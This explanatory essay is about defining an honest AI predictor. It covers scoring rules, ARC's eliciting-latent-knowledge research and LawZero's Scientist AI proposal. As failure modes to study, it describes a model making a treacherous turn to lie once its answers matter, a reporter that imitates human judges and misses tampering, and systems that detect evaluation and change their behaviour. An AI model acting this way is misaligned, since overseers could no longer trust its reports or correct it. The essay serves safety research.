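# Specifying an honest predictor, and how much priority the problem deserves in AI alignment

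## What an honest predictor is

An honest predictor is an AI system that answers questions with what it believes, rather than choosing answers for their effects. Such a system would be useful in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, because people now ask AI systems questions they could not answer themselves, including where the systems' own plans would lead. Evans argues in *Truthful and honest AI* that if a system reports what it believes its actions will cause, developers can use those reports to judge and train it, even when the actions are too complicated for people to evaluate directly.

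The hard part is defining "honest" precisely enough to train such a system toward it. Researchers disagree about the definition, and their disagreements rest on a few concepts, most of them older than AI. The example of a weather forecaster can illustrate them all.

### Beliefs as probabilities

A predictor is a system that takes a question and returns a probability or an answer. Examples include a human forecaster, a neural network that predicts tomorrow's pressure map from today's, and a language model asked whether a drug trial will succeed. A belief here is a probability. Believing at 70% that it will rain tomorrow means considering rain a bit more than twice as likely as a dry day.

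Evidence changes such beliefs according to Bayes' rule. Suppose that in some town it rains on 40 days out of 100. Before she looks at anything else, the forecaster's probability of rain tomorrow is 40%, and this starting point is her *prior*. Then she sees that the barometer has fallen. From experience she knows that it falls before 70% of wet days and before 20% of dry ones. So in 100 days she should expect 28 wet days with a falling barometer (70% of 40) and 12 dry days with one (20% of 60). Of those 40 days, 28 are wet:

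P(rain | fall) = 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.12) = 0.7

This 70% is her *posterior*, the probability she gets by updating the prior on the data. The posterior depends heavily on the prior. A colleague who started from 20% and saw the same barometer would get about 47% without making any mistake in his arithmetic.

### Honest, truthful, calibrated, benign

The forecaster is *honest* if she reports her belief, so if she thinks the chance of rain is 70%, she says 70%. If the radio station insists on an answer without a probability, the honest answer is the outcome she thinks most likely. She says "rain", even though she will be wrong on about three such days in ten. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses this second definition of honesty for AI systems.

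She is *truthful* if her answers are true, whatever she believes. One day's weather cannot make a forecast of 70% true or false, so we have to judge probabilities over many forecasts. She is *calibrated* if it rains on 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she gives. She is *benign* if her errors don't serve any goal, her own or anyone else's.

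An honest system says only what it believes, so it says something false only when it believes something false. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system "undeluded" if it believes only true things. A system that is both honest and undeluded therefore says only true things. Friedl and colleagues prove a version of this for idealized systems, showing that with enough information and capability, the honest answers are exactly the true ones.

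Meteorologists made some of these distinctions decades ago. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) separated consistency (the forecast matches the forecaster's judgment) from quality (it matches the weather) and value (it benefits the people who act on it). His list doesn't include being benign, which is a concern mainly when the forecaster, or someone directing her, has something to gain from the listener.

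Each of the four properties can hold while the others fail. For example, an umbrella seller tampers with a forecaster's barometer so that it falls on dry mornings. The forecaster updates correctly on the false readings and reports exactly what she concludes. She is honest, but her forecasts are wrong, it rains on far fewer than 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and her errors help the seller sell more umbrellas.

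Truthfulness without honesty is more familiar. The forecaster privately expects a dry day but reads out the rival station's "rain", because the rival is usually right, and it rains. Evans gives the example of a system that believes the Earth is flat and says it is round in order to do better on science quizzes. Such a forecaster can be uncalibrated too, if she calls herself "60% sure" of answers that nearly always come true. She can even fail to be benign, if her few misses all fall on days when a client profits from them. (A forecaster who was never wrong would be benign by default, for want of errors.)

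Calibration is the easiest of the four to overrate. A forecaster who announces 40% every day of the year in the town above is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell a wet day from a dry one. They lack what Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call sharpness, meaning concentration on particular outcomes. Worse, a calibrated forecaster can still be deceitful. Suppose she believes the chance of rain is 90% on ten days and 50% on another ten, but announces 70% on all twenty because a client who sells tickets to outdoor concerts wants the 90% days to sound less bad. If her beliefs are calibrated, rain falls on 9 + 5 = 14 of the twenty days, which is 70%, so her announcements look perfectly calibrated too.

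A muddled forecaster who keeps publishing Tuesday's figure on Wednesday is benign, because her errors favor no one. But the figures she publishes are not her beliefs about the day in question, are often wrong, and are badly calibrated. Most people would still hesitate to call her a liar. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, similarly requires that a liar believe the statement is false and intend the listener to accept it.

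### Paying for honesty

Statisticians have long known how to pay a forecaster so that she does best by reporting her beliefs honestly, even though nobody can observe those beliefs. They use a scoring rule, which assigns a number to her forecast once the outcome is known. The log score, for example, is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. Scores are zero or negative, and higher is better.

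Suppose she believes 0.7. Here is what she can expect, by her own lights, from three different reports.

| Reported chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score at a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |

A report of 0.9 scores slightly higher on wet days and much lower on dry ones. In general, a predictor with belief *p* that reports *r* has an expected score of *p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*). The slope with respect to *r* is *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which is zero only at *r* = *p*, where the expected score is highest.

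Some reasonable-looking schemes lack this feature. Suppose we pay her the probability she gave to what happened. If she believes the chance of rain is 70%, she earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average by saying so, but 0.70 by claiming to be certain of rain, so the scheme rewards exaggeration. Gneiting and Raftery call a rule *strictly proper* when reporting one's real belief has a higher expected score than any other report, whatever the belief is. The log score and the Brier score are both strictly proper. The Brier score penalizes the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0). Among forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

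A proper scoring rule also gives the concert client's forecaster a worse score for misreporting her beliefs, even though she would pass a calibration check. She averages −0.61 by announcing 70% on all twenty days. She would have averaged about −0.51 if she had reported her actual beliefs of 90% and 50%.

All this assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome it predicts. That is true of a rain forecast, but an inflation forecast can change how people spend and so change inflation. As Hudson (2025) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules*, the guarantee that honesty is the only optimal report holds for predictions that do not affect the outcome.

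### Why scoring does not settle the matter for AI

Defining an honest AI predictor as one trained on a proper scoring rule has at least three problems, even if we set aside forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict.

One difficulty is that we do not know what a trained model believes. The argument for proper scoring assumes a forecaster who already has a belief and is deciding what to report. Training a neural network involves no such decision. It adjusts the network's internal numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody checks the outputs against a belief at any step. Evans illustrates the difficulty with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. If the model can predict that a scientist would answer "yes" to some question and a layperson "no", does it know that the answer is yes? In some cases researchers can examine a model's internals and determine what it treats as true. Where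 they cannot, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined".

A second problem is that many answers cannot be scored. Friedl and colleagues imagine an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers see the same measurements, so they can check what it says about the temperature, but not what it says about sunshine, which nobody has measured. The model may still be able to infer sunshine rather well, since sunshine affects the temperature. The questions people most want to ask a very capable system are likely to have the same problem.

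The third problem is that good scores in training are evidence only about similar cases. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it receives later. In Friedl and colleagues' example, the weather reporter is trained on data from places where the temperature averages 10°C and then receives reports from countries where it averages 20°C. Or the wind gauge jams, and every later report reads "no wind". A capable system with information about the jam would stop relying on the gauge and infer the wind from the other readings.

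A weather model can be accurate overall and still fail on kinds of events missing from its training data. Sun et al., in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained several versions of the AI weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015, leaving every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above out of one version's data. All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but that one could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms.

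AI forecasters don't always fail outside the range of their training data. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) found that AI systems which forecast a range of outcomes beat the leading physics-based system on record-breaking heat in every region examined. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports the same for most of the weather variables it covers. This may be partly because a record in one place is often ordinary weather somewhere else. The versions of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean basin did show some skill at forecasting them there.

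Alignment researchers worry more about one kind of shift than about hot countries or jammed gauges, because the predictor itself might respond to it. *How likely is a random AGI to be honest?*, a post on an alignment forum (AGI is artificial general intelligence), describes developers who train many models to answer questions, change the context several times, and keep only the models that do well throughout. People then start to base important decisions on the answers, though in principle the new questions need be no harder than the old ones. A model that pursues some goal of its own could make a *treacherous turn*, answering honestly while nothing important depends on its answers and dishonestly once a false answer would advance its goal.

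In the weather case, the forecaster might have a secret stake in a rival port. For a year she makes practice forecasts that nobody uses, and her log score is excellent. When the harbormaster begins closing the harbor based on her forecasts, she starts to exaggerate storms. No score from the practice year could have distinguished her from an honest colleague, because she reported exactly what she believed that year. People disagree about whether training would ever produce an AI system like this. The ability to notice when forecasts start being used is less hypothetical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behavior.

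Researchers have proposed four targets in response to these problems. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a system that reports what it has worked out about the world, even where its questioners cannot check. Getting a system to do this is known as eliciting latent knowledge. LawZero, where Bengio and colleagues developed their proposal, wants a system whose answers approximate the Bayesian posterior given its data, unaffected by what those answers will cause. A reply to *How likely is a random AGI to be honest?* gives up honesty as the target and proposes instead that a system that has predicted accurately should continue to do so, and that any failures should be benign. Proponents of debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, hope to design the contest so that honesty is the winning strategy and training therefore produces it.

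## Honesty as reporting what the model knows

The weather reporter makes inferences about sunshine without a gauge for it. ARC calls what it infers *latent knowledge*, and considers the reporter honest if it shares that knowledge when asked.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) say that an honest trained model should never give one answer while it unambiguously "knows" that another is better. They also want the honest model to take about as much computation to train and run as an ordinary one, and to predict about as well, because otherwise developers would have a reason to build the ordinary one.

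They put "knows" in quotation marks because they have no formal definition of it and don't expect one until somebody solves the problem. Instead, they list signs that a model knows something. Suppose a feature of the model's internal computation reliably correlates with a fact about the world, the model predicts well because of that feature, and it understands how people use the words in the question. If it still gives the wrong answer, they are willing to say it knew better. This is a modest reply to the complaint that honesty is undefined for systems whose beliefs nobody can read, and it doesn't settle borderline cases, which they deliberately set aside. For now, they would be content with a model that never gives a clearly false answer to a straightforward question about physical things.

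### A vault with a camera

The running example is a vault that holds a diamond. The machinery for stopping thieves is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system's core is a model that predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a proposed series of actions. The system searches through many series of actions, scores the predicted footage by how good it would look to people, and carries out the plan with the best score.

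The search selects for footage that looks good, so a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, can score as well as one that stops the thief. More cameras would help for a while, but the owners would have to keep ahead of their own security system as it found plans that fooled the new cameras too.

However, the model could hardly predict the footage correctly without accounting for the tampering. So the owners might question it through a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the model's internal work to answer in ordinary language. They train the reporter on cases people can judge confidently, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will also answer honestly in the hard cases.

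At least two different reporters would pass this training. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the model and the human reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what, so that one can compute probabilities for some variables from the values of others. The human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The model's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

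The *direct reporter* (ARC's "direct translator") finds the points where the model has placed the diamond and checks which of the human's options they fall under. The *human simulator* ignores those points and works out what a person who saw the actions and the predicted footage would conclude. Here is how each would answer "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| What happens | Direct reporter | Human simulator | In the training data? |
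|---|---|---|---|
| A trap door stops the thief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief carries the diamond out in full view | No | No | Yes |
| The thief takes it after clumsily taping a photograph over the lens | No | No | Yes |
| The thief takes it while the camera receives a flawless false picture | No | Yes | No |

The last case is missing from the training data because nobody watching could have labeled it correctly. In every other case the two reporters give the same answers, so they get the same score. A proper scoring rule can't separate them either, because the outcome it scores against here is a person's label.

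Christiano and colleagues think training might well find the direct reporter, since translating what the model has already computed seems the natural way to answer. But mistakes in the labels would favor the human simulator, which reproduces them, over the direct reporter, which is penalized for answering correctly when a label is wrong. If training produced a human simulator, the search would again favor any plan that fools people.

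### Builder and breaker

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses a game to look for a better training strategy. A "builder" proposes a strategy. A "breaker" describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the model works internally. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder may then argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter after all. If that fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

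One counterexample is enough to reject a strategy, however unlikely the case, so the breaker's victories show that a strategy could fail but not how often it would. The authors defend this demanding standard on the grounds that methods that work on systems of about human ability may stop working soon after systems pass that level, leaving little time to invent others. Simple imagined cases are also quick to analyze. The authors concede that no real network will be a tidy Bayes net, but they would find it odd if a method worked on messy networks and failed on a tidy one.

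### Better-informed judges

The builder can get better labels by having one person operate the vault and try to fool another, with the operator supplying the answers. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, while the observer happens to check three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer then gets the question wrong, while the direct reporter gets it right.

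The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more diligent observer, one who checks all hundred. This reporter does perfectly in training and fails only when the vault's AI uses a trick beyond human understanding, such as corrupting the computer's memory using physics nobody has worked out.

So the builder uses AI assistants to widen human understanding by doing experiments and explaining the results. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes for the sake of argument that methods such as debate make these assistants entirely honest and competent. The breaker replies that training a network to predict how a protein folds may take much less compute than training one that can also explain why. If the same is true of vaults, then with any reasonable amount of compute the vault's AI will know things that the assistants have not managed to teach anyone. A reporter that simulates the best-taught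 human will still look perfect in training, but it will miss tampering that this human could not detect.

As a last resort, the builder proposes that people skip the explanations and search directly over changes to their own picture of the world, adopting whichever version predicts best. But that version may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it could predict the footage very well and still have no idea how to answer the question.

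### Finding the diamond among the atoms

This last difficulty is *ontology identification*, working out how a model's concepts correspond to ours. An ontology here is the set of concepts used to describe the world. In the textbook case, the model represents the world as atoms and we think of it as solid objects. A model might also work at a higher level than ours, predicting events from principles of sociology that never mention individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a mismatch that has no such neat description, like the parts of a language model's workings that nobody can interpret.

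A model can be honest without teaching us its concepts. Suppose a model describes the world as constantly changing fields and has no concept of a chair. When we ask whether this is the chair someone was sitting on a minute ago, it should say yes if nothing unusual has happened, because "same chair" is our explanation of why the chair looks the same. If someone has swapped the chair for a carefully chosen copy, it looks the same for a different reason, and an unqualified yes is false.

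Honesty is harder to specify when people hold a wrong theory. People who believe that miasma causes flu might ask a model that knows about viruses whether there was miasma at a party where ten guests fell ill. The authors would like the model to say yes if the guests caught a virus, since the virus produces the pattern that these people call miasma, and no if someone poisoned them. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, and they would not count a failure on such questions against a training strategy.

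They were unsure how much of the remaining difficulty this accounts for, with guesses ranging from 5% to 50%. Much of the rest would come from models that contain goal-directed reasoning of their own.

### Making honest answers the cheap ones

If better labels can't separate the two reporters, a penalty on complexity might. The human simulator has to contain a model of a person, while the direct reporter only has to translate the model's concepts into ours, so the penalty favors the direct reporter as long as the translation is simpler. The breaker points out that the person's complexity is fixed, but the translation can grow with the model and becomes the more complex of the two once there are enough layers between fields, atoms, molecules and diamonds.

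Earlier in 2021, Christiano had tried to get around this problem. He measured the length of a model's description in bits, with each extra bit halving the model's prior probability. In his calculation, describing the world takes *N* bits, where *N* is about a trillion. A good enough description of the world already includes people and how they talk, so the human simulator needs perhaps 1,000 more bits to point to the answers they would give, whereas the direct reporter needs perhaps 10,000 more to specify what the words mean.

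Human simulator: *N* + 1,000

Direct reporter: *N* + 10,000

Simplicity therefore favors the simulator by 9,000 bits, which is an overwhelming margin. Christiano's idea was to learn both reporters at once, together with half of the world model but none of the facts about how people answer questions. This first stage costs *N*/2 + 11,000 bits. The second stage fills in the rest of the world, on the condition that the two reporters agree on the training questions. Most ways of filling in the people would have them talking nonsense. If only one in 2^10,000 has them using words correctly, the condition does 10,000 bits' worth of describing for free:

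(*N*/2 + 11,000) + (*N*/2 − 10,000) = *N* + 1,000

In this way, learning to answer honestly can make up for the extra learning it requires. The dictionary is a lot to learn, but it also contains a great deal of information about the people who speak the language, which the model would otherwise have to learn separately. In the best case, a longer dictionary saves correspondingly more of that separate learning.

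The argument so far only brings the honest model level with the simulator. To break the tie, Christiano added questions that an ordinary judge gets wrong and a slower, more careful process gets right. A simulator of the ordinary judge fails on these. A simulator of the careful process fits them, but he supposed that it would take more bits to describe and would save few, because the careful process usually agrees with the ordinary judge. The honest model then wins by a small margin. Every step rests on a guess about what is simpler than what, and Christiano doubted that many of the details would last. The added questions also don't settle what happens when the careful process is wrong, which is the case the breaker cares about.

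The builder can also penalize computation time. The human simulator has to work through a person's whole picture of the world to answer even one question, while the direct reporter can look up what the model has already concluded. But if the model's net has ten trillion variables, a lookup may involve a large share of them, and simulating a person well enough for the training questions may be fairly easy. This counterexample is weaker than the others. It fails if someone can find training questions that are hard for the simulator and easy for the direct reporter, and the authors leave open whether anyone can.

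A variant rewards reporters for relying on early stages of the model's computation, on the theory that the model computes where the diamond is before it computes what the camera shows. The breaker imagines a robber who rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the robber has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though it may still be stolen. A reporter rewarded for answering early can therefore answer "safe" at once, based on what people will believe.

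Finally, people can compare answers across many cases. For example, two plans might both involve tampering and have nearly identical actions and footage, but with the tampering visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the visible case looks like a human simulator. To pass such checks, a dishonest reporter would have to give consistent answers across a huge number of situations, and with enough of them honesty might take less computation. The breaker replies that the reporter needs only to look consistent to a human checker, and the effort this takes depends mainly on the checker. For a large enough model, it could still take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight", but the strategies that combine consistency with limits on computation seem the most promising of those they consider.

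### The prize

At the end of 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited the public to play builder. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy. To win, an entry had to survive all the existing counterexamples, so that the breaker would need a new one, but it did not have to solve the problem.

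ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in 2022. The prizes led to new proposals and counterexamples and brought many more people to the problem. While the contest was still open, ARC paid for four earlier proposals and added the counterexamples that defeated them to its list. By then the list included a case in which a vault's camera and machinery are so completely cut off from the world that no later action would reveal anything wrong.

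ARC did not accept any strategy from the contest as a solution. It had suspected that better data alone would not be enough, and told entrants that they would probably have to "open up the black box" and train on the model's internal structure as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues have since proved a version of that suspicion as an impossibility theorem.

### From translating to explaining

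ARC's next attempt did examine the model's internals. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, a post on its blog from late 2022, describes three steps: define mathematically what an explanation of a model's behavior is, find such explanations, and check whether a new instance of the behavior happens for the same reason. In the vault, the camera usually shows a diamond because there is a diamond in front of it. If a plan leads to the same footage for some other reason, an alarm goes off. ARC calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection*. It is attractive because it only requires detecting that the usual explanation no longer applies, without translating the model's concepts or understanding how the footage was produced. ARC writes in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* that it is "no longer pursuing" most of the approaches from 2021.

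*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) moves further from the vault example. It asks how to estimate the chance that a model will do something catastrophic, given a detector that recognizes catastrophes. Running the model on random inputs won't work if the event is rare enough. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who understands this structure can estimate each chance separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs. ARC conjectures that every neural network has a short explanation, possibly unintelligible to people, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average behavior at least as well as sampling does.

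It has shown something like this for very simple networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports a method that estimates the average output of a basic kind of neural network without running it. When the network is wide, the method is more accurate than sampling. The networks are untrained, with random settings, so they have no latent knowledge to report. Hilton compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

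David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that the approach will work in the cases that matter. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he argues that a search for explanations has limited capacity and would have to use some of it on a model's hidden plans. He sees no reason why it would, since those plans make no difference to how well the model does in training. In a 2026 reply, ARC says its answers to most such questions are now much clearer.

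Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the organization about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but less likely than not that finding them will be practical. He also argues that if researchers understood why a model's predictions are good in training, they could foresee when the predictions would go bad, for example "because it only tells the truth when it believes it is being trained". The same understanding should distinguish the direct reporter from the human simulator, which give the same answers in training for different reasons.

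But ARC has mostly postponed the part of its program closest to the vault problem. Neyman and colleagues note that a model smarter than the catastrophe detector could fool it. This is the vault problem with the detector in place of the person watching the camera, and they largely leave it aside. Michael Winer, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient and says it is mostly "on the back burner". He can't say how it would work, and doubts anyone else at ARC can. He also thinks ARC has neglected the question of what to align a model to, which includes the technical problem of distinguishing an AI that makes the world good from one that makes its user think the world is good.

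## Honesty as matching a Bayesian posterior

ARC starts with a model that has already acquired knowledge and looks for a way to get honest answers out of it. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, wants to train a model from scratch that outputs only probabilities. Its designers would specify in advance what those probabilities should be.

The proposal builds on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), in which Bengio, Cohen and others warned that the race to build general-purpose AI agents could lead to what LawZero's summary calls "a potentially irreversible loss of human control". They offered a safer path called "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without trying to change it. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that two stages of current training can each give a model goals that nobody chose. A model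 that learns to imitate human text may also pick up human drives, including the drive to survive. Further training on people's ratings then rewards the model for the effect its answers have on the raters.

They call a predictor honest if it approximates the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset:

P*ₙ*(*y* | *x*) = P₀(*y* | *x*, D*ₙ*)

Here P₀ is the prior, D*ₙ* is a dataset of *n* records, *y* is a statement that is either true or false, and *x* is the context of the question. The trained predictor's answer is Q(*y* | *x*), which should be as close to P*ₙ*(*y* | *x*) as possible. The posterior can serve as a standard of honesty because it has no separate policy for what to report, unlike the forecaster with a stake in a rival port, who has a belief and then decides what to announce.

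A predictor can meet this standard and still be wrong. One trained only on medical records from before 1980 might well say that stress causes most stomach ulcers. That answer would be honest, although we now know that a bacterium causes many of them. Too little data, too little computing power or a bad prior can lead to errors, and a prior could even favor an explanation whose errors serve someone's interest. Bengio and colleagues include "calibrated" in what they mean by honest, but the umbrella seller's tampered barometer would fool their predictor too and make its forecasts badly calibrated.

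### Rewriting the data

An ordinary language model trained on the sentence "The Earth is flat" learns to produce more text like it. LawZero would first rewrite the training data so that every record is true. Each record would be either a *factual observation* (a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proved statement) or a *communication act*, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. LawZero calls this rewriting *contextualization*. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) called it "truthification".

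The Flat Earth Society, for instance, claims on its website that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The contextualized record contains only the true statement that the Society's list of frequently asked questions included this claim in 2025. Whether the Earth accelerates upward is a separate question, which the predictor has to answer from all the evidence.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with the words "the Earth is flat". An ordinary model would start to repeat the claim, while a predictor trained on contextualized data would learn more about the people who post it. If these people would post the same thing whatever the Earth's shape, then by Bayes' rule their posts don't change the probability that the Earth is flat, however many there are.

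Reports of a claim are stronger evidence when they are independent than when they copy one another. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 10%, and each of three laboratories would report it with probability 60% if it is true and 20% if it is false. One report triples the odds from 1:9 to 1:3, which is a probability of 25%. If the other two laboratories worked independently, their reports raise the odds to 3:1, or 75%. If they copied the first, the probability stays at 25%. So the predictor has to learn which sources are reliable and which repeat each other, and it can use the records of who said what, where and when.

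If it is unclear whether a text should count as fact, the rule is to rewrite it as a communication act, even if it is a claim in a scientific paper. The published examples don't always follow this rule. Bengio and colleagues list "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* does the same with "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Neither is a direct measurement, a program's output or a theorem. The labels matter because the predictor has to accept whatever is labelled as fact. Bengio and colleagues say what contextualization must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it.

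### Truth as a hidden variable

Once the data distinguish claims from facts, users can ask about either. If they ask what someone would write, the predictor answers roughly as an ordinary language model would. It should give its own probability when they ask whether X is true. In the vault example, the first kind of question would get the human simulator's answer, and LawZero hopes the second would get the direct reporter's.

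Outside mathematics and measurement, nearly all the data are communication acts, so the predictor would get little training on questions of fact. LawZero's solution is to treat the truth of a claim as a hidden variable. Whenever a record says that someone claimed X, the predictor must include "X is true" among the possible explanations for the claim. Others might be that the person was lying, joking or misinformed. To explain the record well, the predictor has to assign sensible probabilities to these explanations, so it gets training in judging whether X is true even though nobody has labeled X true or false.

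There are far too many possible explanations to consider them all. A second trained component, the *Explainer*, proposes a few that seem relevant, and the predictor judges how likely they are. For example, we might ask whether a new drug will lower blood pressure, and the Explainer might propose that the drug blocks a certain receptor. If the predictor gives this a probability of 30%, and thinks the drug has an 80% chance of working if it blocks the receptor and a 10% chance if it doesn't, the answer is

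0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

In practice, the system would sample several sets of explanations and average the results. It could also show the explanations to the user, as a mathematician might show a sketch of a proof.

Suppose the predictor gives 50% when we ask it about the drug directly. Then its probabilities contradict each other, and training should push them together. Fornasiere and colleagues think the Explainer therefore needs no special trust, and can propose misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the predictor evaluates them neutrally. This would be right for a perfectly coherent predictor, which would reach the same 31% whatever explanation it was given. A real predictor will be somewhat incoherent, and an Explainer might sway it by never mentioning an awkward possibility.

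### The training objective

Training would minimize an objective J, which is zero when the predictor matches the posterior on every permitted question and positive otherwise:

J(P*ₙ*) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every Q other than P*ₙ*

The log score can be calculated only if we know whether it rained. J has to penalize a wrong probability even when nobody will ever observe the outcome, and without access to the posterior, which takes too much computation to calculate. Bengio and colleagues describe training as the removal of inconsistencies among the predictor's beliefs. But consistency can't be enough, because the forecaster who started with a 40% chance of rain and the colleague who started with 20% were both consistent, so J also has to tie the predictor to one prior and dataset. The paper lists the properties J must have but does not construct a J that has them.

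The prior is meant to be broad and to favor causal models with short descriptions. The network would start from random settings. Starting from an existing language model would require less training, but such a model learned from uncontextualized data, so Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning one only as an experiment. They argue that their predictor could in principle do whatever a language model does. For example, it could give the probability that the next word is "rain" as the total probability of all continuations that begin with "rain".

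### The guardrail

A predictor that honestly answers every question would help people make poisons. LawZero therefore puts a *guardrail* around it. Designers choose a harmful event H. Before the system releases an answer *q*, it asks the predictor how likely H is if it releases the answer, and how likely H is if it says nothing. It then compares the log-odds, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)):

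added risk = logit Q(H | release *q*) − logit Q(H | withhold)

A negative result counts as zero. If the added risk reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the answer and returns "noprediction".

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. LawZero doesn't give the chance of harm without the answer. If it is 1%, the added risk in log odds is −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75. The answer would then multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so any reasonable threshold would block it.

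Because the rule works with odds, it can block a small increase in the chance of a rare harm while allowing a much larger increase in the chance of a common one. With α = 0.5, it blocks an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, since the added risk is about 0.69. It allows an answer that raises the chance from 30% to 31%, since the added risk is about 0.05, even though the increase in probability is a hundred times as large.

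Small risks can also accumulate. Ten answers that each add 0.4 to the log-odds of harm would all pass, but if their effects add up, together they would multiply the odds of harm by about 55. Bengio and colleagues say developers must separately check or assume that the whole series of answers is safe enough. The rule also assumes that silence is the safe choice, which may not be true in an emergency.

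The guardrail applies a rule that depends on consequences. Bengio and colleagues don't consider this a breach of honesty, because the rule is in ordinary code outside the predictor, where people can inspect it, and it can only withhold answers, not change them.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

The predictor itself should have no such concern. LawZero compares a predictor with this concern to a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result accurately. He could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly on purpose. Rewarding him for accuracy would encourage him to do this.

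*Consequence-invariant training* aims to remove the encouragement by never favoring a predictor because of what its released answers would cause. This rules out rewarding the predictor for its accuracy after release, or saving several versions during training and keeping the one that performs best in real use. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, which the guardrail requires. People who later observe those effects can add them to the data for a new predictor as ordinary records.

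To formalize this, we can think of a goal as a broken symmetry. Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. We can test for preferences by swapping outcomes that are equal in every other respect and seeing whether anything changes.

Imagine a complete list of the ways the world might go. A *reshuffling* σ (sigma) pairs each possible world with another so that the past stays exactly as it was and every event keeps the same prior probability. If a fair coin will be tossed tomorrow, σ might swap heads and tails. Write σ*y* for the statement that *y* becomes after the swap, so that "heads" becomes "tails". A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

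Q(σ*y* | σ*x*) = Q(*y* | *x*)

In the case of the coin, this forces it to give heads and tails the same probability.

The posterior always has this property, and the proof is short. By definition, P*ₙ*(σ*y* | σ*x*) is the prior probability of σ*y* given σ*x* and the data. The data belong to the past, so σ leaves them alone and we can write σD*ₙ* in place of D*ₙ*. Writing the conditional probability as a fraction gives

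P*ₙ*(σ*y* | σ*x*) = P₀(σ*y* and σ*x* and σD*ₙ*) / P₀(σ*x* and σD*ₙ*)

Reshuffling doesn't change prior probabilities, so we can remove every σ on the right:

= P₀(*y* and *x* and D*ₙ*) / P₀(*x* and D*ₙ*) = P*ₙ*(*y* | *x*)

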